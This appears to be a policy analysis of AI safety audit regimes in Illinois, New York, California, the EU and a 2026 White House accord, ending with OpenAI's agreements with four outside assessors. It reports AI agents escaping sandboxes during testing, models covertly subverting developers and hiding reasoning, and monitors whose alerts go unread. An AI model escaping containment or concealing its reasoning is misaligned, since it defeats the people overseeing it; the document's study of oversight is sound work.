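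It is less clear when New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement. The California committee wrote in July 2025 that the act required independent audits, and called this arguably the most important difference between the two states' bills. But the committee's footnote cites an earlier print of the New York bill than the one Governor Hochul signed. IAPP's account of the original act mentions annual safety reviews that developers would conduct themselves, but no outside auditor. The legislature may therefore have removed the audit requirement before Hochul began to negotiate. Her amendments then brought the law closer to California's, which by that time had no audit requirement either.

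A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules. It is uncertain whether the office could use that power to require outside checks, and the New York Law Journal notes that the office's authority is narrower than the bill's sponsors had hoped.

### What an Illinois auditor must examine

Illinois requires large AI developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as the only way the state goes beyond California and New York. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest,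 so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that also promotes the developer's products to its own clients has one.

The auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for documents that someone might try to steal, but they slow the auditor down, and the act sets no minimum time for the work.

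Law firms differ on what the audit examines. Akerman reads it as a check on whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols". Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as showing that a developer's processes are "actually operating as intended", which is closer to a controls audit.

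The text partly supports each of them. The auditor examines compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, cover all ten topics, publish its risk summaries and avoid false statements. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend ways to improve compliance. The report must also include a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, in particular how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for carrying out these duties.

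Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The two offices may ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have explicitly allowed the attorney general to request unredacted copies. The Illinois act does require the developer to keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could demand it later.

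A developer can face a penalty for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework, but not for a poor assessment of its internal controls alone.

### Two frameworks, the same testing

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical large developers. Alder's framework says that at least 12 full-time testers will spend 30 working days on each new model before its release. Birch's says that the company tests each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. One autumn, both companies launch three models close together, and each gives every model four testers for ten days. That is 40 working days of testing per model, compared with the minimum of 360 that Alder promised.

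Alder's auditor finds that the company broke its framework three times and reports a material deviation. If a court treated each launch as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $7 million. Birch's auditor confirms that testing took place before each release and reports substantial compliance, although the public has had the same protection from both companies.

Alder's lawyers will now suggest that it adopt Birch's wording, the same option that the company with ten alert reviewers had. The act permits this if Alder publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Because the law punishes the developer that made a precise promise, it gives every developer a reason to be vague.

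An audit against a developer's own framework has a narrower scope because the developer chooses the rules it is checked against. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the California committee that added the audit duty. Bloomberg Law quotes her as saying at the time that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them.

Illinois's list of ten topics doesn't stop Birch from passing an audit. Birch must describe its thresholds and governance, and an auditor could object if it left either out, but it can cover every topic without saying how many people do the work.

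The assessment of internal controls is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on anything Birch promised. The auditor has to consider whether the executive in charge of the framework had real power, which should include the power to hold back one of those three launches. This means the audit reviews capacity a little, so the claim that these audits never look beyond the framework is too strong. An auditor with a background in financial controls might also report that giving four testers ten days is a badly designed control.

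But the act doesn't require the auditor to do that. It doesn't define how much testing is enough, and it directs the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial audits but mostly not for AI audits. Birch also chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire somebody else next year. An audit in Illinois must therefore deal with authority, at least briefly, but it can leave out staffing, computing power and research.

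### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California added SB 813, a law on who may verify AI systems, and AB 1405, a law on registering auditors. In the versions that legislators debated in 2025, SB 813 had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 had auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about them. SB 53 changed a great deal before the governor signed it, so the 2025 versions are only a rough guide to the final laws.

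Those versions dealt more with who conducts audits than with what audits examine. Under SB 813, each private organisation would have proposed its own plan for judging whether a model's risks were acceptable, and the attorney general would have decided whether the plan was good enough. Some organisations could have included staffing in their plans while others left it out. AB 1405 applied to audits that another statute required, and SB 53, as Newsom signed it, does not require any.

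A register gives the public somewhere to report a dishonest auditor and makes it harder for a firm with no relevant experience to sell certificates. But it can't make a competent auditor examine something outside the terms of the engagement.

### What federal law could change

Congress was considering bills on frontier models when California passed SB 53. The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that uses Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP reports. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so federal law could displace them before any auditor has reported.

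California may accept a federal standard in place of its own incident reporting if the federal one is at least roughly as strict, even if it doesn't include an audit. Illinois lets a developer comply with its whole act by following a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois act or stricter. The clause describes these as audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and of its incident reporting. An auditor who examined the assessment might have to judge whether Birch's ten days of testing were enough to support its conclusions. So, on one reading, the federal audits that Illinois would accept could go deeper than the audits Illinois requires.

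Congress could still override the Illinois audit requirement. A state can set conditions for federal rules it accepts voluntarily, but not for federal rules that preempt its own. If a federal statute barred states from regulating frontier developers and required no audit, it would leave the country without one. If it required a broader audit, that might be worth the loss of state rules. The content of the federal audit therefore matters more than whether states keep their powers.

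### The case for narrow duties, and against them

Legislators have good reasons to prefer duties that an auditor can check. Like judges, they would struggle to set a staffing level that stayed right for long. Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and a framework that the developer revises every year can do that. Courts also need a definite standard to enforce. If the law required "adequate" safety staff, each side could find an expert to support its own figure.

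Making developers keep their promises still matters. Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked its reputation and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public, but now it violates a statute. Auditors can also apply a narrow standard consistently, which is important because the profession is so new that California's legislators wanted to give it until 2030 to develop.

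A company can keep all its promises and still be unable to control its models. To justify the audit, the California committee quoted the working group's argument that developers alone can't fully understand their technology's dangers, and that independent assessors with different backgrounds would notice what they had missed. But the committee proposed an audit of compliance with the developers' own protocols. Such an audit is independent, as the working group wanted, but it does little to find dangers the developer has overlooked, because it starts from the risks the developer has already listed.

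The objection to narrow duties is strong, but legislators could meet it without guessing at numbers. They could add an eleventh topic to the framework, covering the staff, computing power and research that the developer will devote to each of the other ten, and the point at which it will slow down if it falls short. Birch would still choose its own figures, and it might choose low ones. But both Birch and Alder would have to publish their figures, so readers could compare them, and an auditor could check them against payroll records and dates.

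## The European Union's code: a duty to resource safety work

American legislators have not required developers to disclose the staff and computing power behind their safety frameworks, but Europe has gone some way towards doing so. The European Union's AI Act places duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model, and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely through the EU. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the heavier duties: developers must test their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties do not mention staff or money.

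The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its chapter on systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Commission counts most of the relevant developers as signatories, and Arab48 reports that its list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

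Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that a developer may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta therefore owes the same legal duties as OpenAI. Adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code itself. If a signatory gave its safety team too few resources, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed to assess and reduce its risks properly. The company could not easily reply that resources are irrelevant, because the code it signed lists them.

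### Responsibility and resources

Measure 8.1 of the chapter concerns who is responsible for systemic risk. A developer satisfies it if a board committee or another independent body oversees the work, and the executives who run research and products answer for the risks they create. An executive who doesn't run research or products has to monitor them, and somebody such as a head of internal audit has to tell the board whether the arrangement is adequate. Job descriptions, reporting lines and minutes would show whether a company had done this, but not necessarily whether the monitoring executive could stop a launch, a power the measure doesn't mention. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to describe to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, how it decided to go ahead with each model, so the office might at least learn who made the decision.

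Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks" to the people who hold these responsibilities. The resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

The stricter reading of Measure 8.2 is the better one, because the measure carries out part of Commitment 8, in which signatories promise to allocate appropriate resources, and because, under a recital, every measure is to be interpreted in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. On a narrow reading, the board would only have to oversee the allocation, and a yearly agenda item would be enough.

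To check compliance, an examiner would want the numbers of safety staff and vacancies, the budgets that teams requested and received, and records of how long safety researchers waited for computing time. Refused requests would probably be the most informative. The chapter doesn't require a company to send the AI Office most of this information. Measure 7.3 does require each Model Report, the safety file that a developer gives the office when it releases a model, to describe the access and other resources that evaluation teams received. It has no similar requirement for the people who monitor models after release or respond to incidents. Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep track of its "key decisions" on risk and provide them on request. A refusal to hire more people to review alerts might count as one, but the company would be the first to judge that.

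The code provides even less for long-term safety research. It directs resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, who may not include a team studying why models misbehave. A recital mentions encouraging developers to advance the science of safety, but no measure requires them to set aside resources for it.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what developers of models with systemic risk accept as best. If every developer employed too few reviewers, each could therefore cite the others' staffing as best practice. The requirement that measures be "suitable and necessary" prevents this to some extent, and a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have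 to match at least the state of the art. But the state of the art is much harder to identify for the size of a monitoring team than for testing a model for biological risks, where an expert can look it up.

Even for access to models, which people have studied more, "appropriate" covers a wide range. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) matches the glossary's three standards to three levels of access. At the lowest level, which the paper equates with best practice, outsiders can query a model and read its answers but learn little else about it. At the highest, they can also examine its internal workings and retrain it. A developer could call either level appropriate, but would have to justify the choice by the size of the risk.

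Appendix 3.4, on the teams that test models, is more definite. It gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, and requires adequate staffing, computing budgets and engineering support. It also gives an example of adequate testing time, at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and this provision covers outside evaluators too. SecureBio's four days with Astra fall far short of that, though OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet the requirement. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can argue that its case is different, since the 20 days are only an example, but it has to make that argument. The chapter gives no such number for monitoring staff.

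### Risk culture

Measure 8.3 addresses culture directly, unlike the statutes behind California's suit. It requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it.

The measure gives examples of a healthy culture. In its examples, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Incentives discourage reckless choices, and the staff who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased. Employees say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. The company acts on internal reports and does not retaliate against anyone who informs the authorities.

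Some of these would leave good evidence. An examiner could read the bonus rules for a research director, or check what happened to ten internal complaints. But the list is only illustrative, and a company could choose the items that are easiest to document. It could send every employee the whistleblowing policy once a year and never run a survey. If it did run one and the results were bad, Measure 8.3 would not require it to send them to the AI Office.

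### Assessment from inside and outside

Measure 1.3 requires a developer to assess its framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The developer must judge whether the framework's processes are appropriate for the risks, given how it expects to develop and use its models over the coming year. It must also record where it failed to follow the framework, and plan remedies if it might fail again. The assessment combines the compliance and adequacy reviews that Homewood and colleagues separated and, like a capacity review, it is forward-looking.

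This measure would work well for the hypothetical company with ten alert reviewers. The company must act before the annual date if a safeguard is likely to become materially less effective, and a tenfold rise in alerts would make its monitoring much less effective. The code would therefore require an assessment, and probably a hiring plan, before reviewers missed their first deadline. The weakness is that the company assesses itself. Under Measure 1.4 it sends the AI Office its unredacted framework and any updates, but the office would have to request the assessment.

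The code involves outside evaluators at several points. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test a model unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. These rights are stronger than those of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

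But these evaluators examine models. Appendix 4.5 adds outside security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and Measure 8.1 mentions external assurance "as appropriate". No clause requires an independent examiner to check whether the resources under Measure 8.2 are sufficient. A developer can therefore meet every firm requirement for outside assessment without showing anyone its safety budget.

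### The Commission's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though developers had longer to bring models already on the market into compliance. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year and relied on developers' voluntary cooperation in the meantime. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model built for cybersecurity, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that European regulators still depended on such offers.

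Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with a cap of $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or have it recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

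The most useful of these powers for examining capacity is the power to request information, because testing a model can show that it is dangerous but not how many people the developer has watching it. Under Article 91 the Commission can request any information it needs to check compliance with the duties on systemic risk, and must warn the company that it may be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That should cover headcounts and budgets, because the code treats them as part of managing risk. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, and etailment reports that it is building secure test environments for this.

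### What the Commission has asked

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, these requests concerned copyright and training data, and the Commission sent a separate set on safety to developers it did not name. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many companies had to answer questions on safety.

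Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary of a Euractiv report, gives the fullest account of the safety questions. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and buildings, including against theft by people or by other AI systems. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave Portuguese journalists a similar description of the requests in November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

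None of these accounts mentions a question about staff, budgets, computing power or risk culture. The Commission hasn't published the requests, so it may have asked about them, and a developer might volunteer such information when explaining its monitoring. But the public evidence suggests the requests were about safeguards, so they were closer to a controls audit than a capacity review.

On 6 November the Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't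 know what their agents were doing. That is at least partly a problem of capacity, because the companies need people to read what the monitors record.

The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. If new models are harder to monitor, a team that was large enough last year may be too small now. Virkkunen told the journalists that formal investigations could follow. By late November the Commission had not announced a finding against either company.

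### An early duty, or paperwork

On the optimistic reading, the code improves on the American state laws by making a developer's capacity to keep AI safe a legal matter before anyone is hurt. The Commission can ask about the people and computing power behind a safety framework, and the developer has to plan a year ahead.

Lawyers and officials disagree, however, about when the duty begins. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who largely accepts this. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. But Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48, and the code's recitals include development before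 release. If the official is right, the Commission could not have asked whether OpenAI had enough people watching its July tests until after the agents had escaped. The duty would then apply to unreleased models too late to do what its supporters want.

On a pessimistic reading, a duty without a benchmark turns into paperwork. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has a section on allocating appropriate resources and another on risk culture. A company could copy those headings and write beneath them that its board reviews resources every year. That statement could be true, and board minutes could prove it, even if most alerts went unread.

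Still, the missing benchmark matters less in extreme cases. Ten reviewers who together can read 500 alerts a day are not "suitable" for 4,000, and the Commission wouldn't need an industry standard to establish that. It would have more trouble with a company that had 30 reviewers and a filter that might not work, because two honest experts could disagree about whether that was enough. So the Commission can probably use the clause against gross neglect but not against a moderate shortage, and only if it asks for the company's figures on reviewers and alerts.

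### Forty people

Enforcement also requires people who can judge the answers. Before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's report on the reply said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The EU's cybersecurity agency helps them, and a scientific panel of 60 experts advises them.

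Forty people could not test every important model by the code's own standard. If three testers spent 20 business days on each of the four risks every signatory must consider (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation), each model would take 240 days of work, slightly more than one person works in a year. If ten developers each released two major models a year, testing them would occupy about 22 people, more than half the safety staff, not counting the time needed to read Model Reports and incident reports.

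In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Claims about resources would be among the quicker ones to check, since examining payrolls and computing logs takes less time than examining a model. Interpreting those records would still require people who have run a safety team and know what a shortage looks like.

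The office's advantage over any hired auditor is that it receives unredacted Model Reports from rival companies. It could compare the staff, days and computing power that each company gave its evaluators, ask for the same figures on monitoring, and publish the ranges without naming the companies. A developer at the bottom of a range would then have to explain why its resources were appropriate.

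## The White House accord and OpenAI's four outside assessors

No US federal statute gives an agency a right to developers' safety files like the AI Office's, and the White House has relied on a promise instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to control and audit frontier models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

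### Four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's main clauses, which set out four layers. In the first, each company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from breaking into technical systems. In the second layer, the company "empower[s]" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that problems are fixed. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company acts on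 them.

A capacity reviewer would examine whether the internal team and the board committee have the authority they need, but the four layers don't specify whether either can stop a training run or a launch. OpenAI already has a board committee with some influence over these decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, finds this encouraging but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee used its powers.

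### What "as intended" covers

The external auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a controls audit that covers how the controls operate but may not cover their design, depending on how the auditor interprets "intended". If it means, for example, that the company intended its staff to review every alert within 24 hours, the auditor only has to check the log. If it means that the company intended its models not to hack anyone, as the first layer requires, the auditor also has to consider whether 24 hours is fast enough. The accord permits the narrower reading, which makes the audit cheaper, but the broader one would protect the public better.

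The third layer also doesn't cover the response to what the monitors detect. An auditor of the 20 September escape could truthfully report that detection had worked as intended, even though the training run allegedly continued for two hours after the alert. The internal team and the board committee are responsible for fixing problems, and the accord doesn't have the external auditor check their work.

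None of the four layers mentions the size of the safety staff, their budget, their computing power or their research. The hypothetical company with ten reviewers would pass if its controls worked on the day of the audit, whatever its forecast. The layers also don't specify how often audits happen, how long they last or how much of each audit the public may read.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. Each company can choose its own assessor and negotiate the terms. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, and they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually. Until that happens, there is no penalty for ignoring the steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating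 ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

A company that signed and did nothing might still get into legal trouble. The signatories have publicly committed to these controls and audits, so if one never hired an auditor, California's attorney general could use that as evidence for a claim of deception.

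### OpenAI's agreements

Seven weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work would support its commitments under the accord. Depending on the evaluation, assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). The terms differ a good deal among the four assessors, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes them at length.

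METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model attempts tasks and OpenAI's software rewards success. Its staff can sample the run's checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records to search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its methods as it learns more, so it can follow up anything odd it finds. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such assessments. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

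Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It gets the tests, relevant results, selected models and safety documents, and access to researchers for context. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the model at the centre of the Hugging Face attack was still in internal testing. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would bring an outsider much closer to knowing who at OpenAI can block a release.

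Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi likens this to contract work, which seems fair. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

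### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's published terms are more detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. The terms call such behaviour subversion and set out four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
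2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

To test the first claim, Apollo Research has to study how OpenAI trained the model. If a scorer rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, training may have taught the model to hide what it does. Apollo had already argued that tests of a finished model can't settle this. It wanted outsiders to examine checkpoints, training tasks, rewards and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI is giving it checkpoints, relevant training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions in training. The intervention records would most interest someone reviewing OpenAI's capacity to keep AI safe, because they might show how long staff took to notice a problem and who decided what to do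 about it.

The second and third claims are negative, and a sample can only put an upper limit on how often something might be happening. Suppose Apollo's team read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal sessions and found no attempt at subversion. They could then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, there could still have been as many as 1,000 attempts. If the team could recognise only half of the attempts it read, the limit would rise to 2,000. The third claim depends on the fourth because finding no attempts is weak evidence if a model can hide its reasoning.

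Defining the scope by claims lets readers know in advance what would count against OpenAI, and Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. That makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow result as a general approval. But Apollo may not examine anything outside the four claims. All four could be true of the company with ten reviewers even after alerts had reached 4,000 a day. A monitor would detect the subversive reasoning and raise an alert, but the alert would wait in the queue with thousands of others.

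OpenAI had treated outside testing as a way to check claims for at least a year. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. The definition covers models and safeguards but does not mention the company's staffing or budget.

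### Safety cases

OpenAI describes its own safety process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days after it announced the agreements. Models start in sandboxed research, move on to practical work by OpenAI's employees, and finally reach the public. Each move requires a safety review. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run or deployment is safe enough to go ahead. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back.

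A simple safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. Three claims would support it. The first is that the model has little tendency to misbehave, with test results as evidence. The second is that the sandbox would contain a model that did misbehave, which OpenAI could support with results from its continuous trials, in which its strongest models try to break out. The third is that if the sandbox failed, monitors would catch the model and somebody would intervene in time.

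OpenAI describes the outside assessments as "complementing" its safety cases. In this example, Transluce would judge the tests behind the first supporting claim, and METR would look for misbehaviour those tests had missed. Apollo would examine the same claim and part of the claim about monitors, and Goodfire could add evidence from inside the model. None of the four is assigned to focus on the sandbox or to judge whether the whole argument is sound.

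OpenAI's September plan was broader than the November agreements. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that the plan provided for outside assessment of safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents. The November agreements are only a first phase, so the rest may follow. Until then, the main check on a safety case is internal. OpenAI's staff "may" take their decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee oversees the process.

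A safety case that claims somebody would intervene in time also has to address capacity. To support that claim, OpenAI would need to show how many people are on duty, how long alerts wait for a response and who can halt a run. An assessor with the power to reject a safety case that lacks this evidence would be doing much of a capacity review.

The accord requires less than that. METR's proposed study of OpenAI's monitors best fits the accord's third layer because it would examine whether monitoring works, but it is also the one assessment whose scope is still unsettled. thezvi considers it plausible that OpenAI is meeting its commitments under the accord, and it probably is, but mainly because the accord leaves so much to the company.

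### "Employee-like access"

Sam Altman had promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, he said that OpenAI would too, and would give them "employee-like access" to its internal systems. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

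Critics argue that the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also often approve the members of an assessor's team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

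Assessors might learn more about capacity from Slack than from source code. Employees are likely to complain to one another about an alert backlog or a refused request for computing time well before anyone puts it in a formal report. Interviews would bring out some of these complaints, but a list of approved interviewees lets the company leave out the people with the most to complain about. Nothing suggests that OpenAI drew up its list for that purpose.

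The questions are also narrow. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments even checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", though he considers the agreements reasonable collaborations if better ones follow.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. That fear is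 reasonable when the evaluators work for several of these companies.

The arrangement is also a large improvement on what came before. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI in the summer. That gives them time to read far more of the evidence themselves.

But more time doesn't give the assessors the same access as employees. OpenAI had already started to qualify Altman's promise in September, when its plan called for clearly defined questions, agreed in advance, and for access in proportion to them, subject to legal, security and intellectual-property limits. An employee who comes across something worrying, by contrast, can usually ask a colleague about it, whether or not anyone agreed on the question in advance. The November agreements follow the September plan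 fairly closely, so the plan, rather than Altman's promise, probably reflected the company's actual position.

### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI has loosened its publication rules since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about it. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to try out an embedded evaluation of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

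Apollo has better terms for its two reports, one on training incentives and the other on its remaining three claims. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. However, OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

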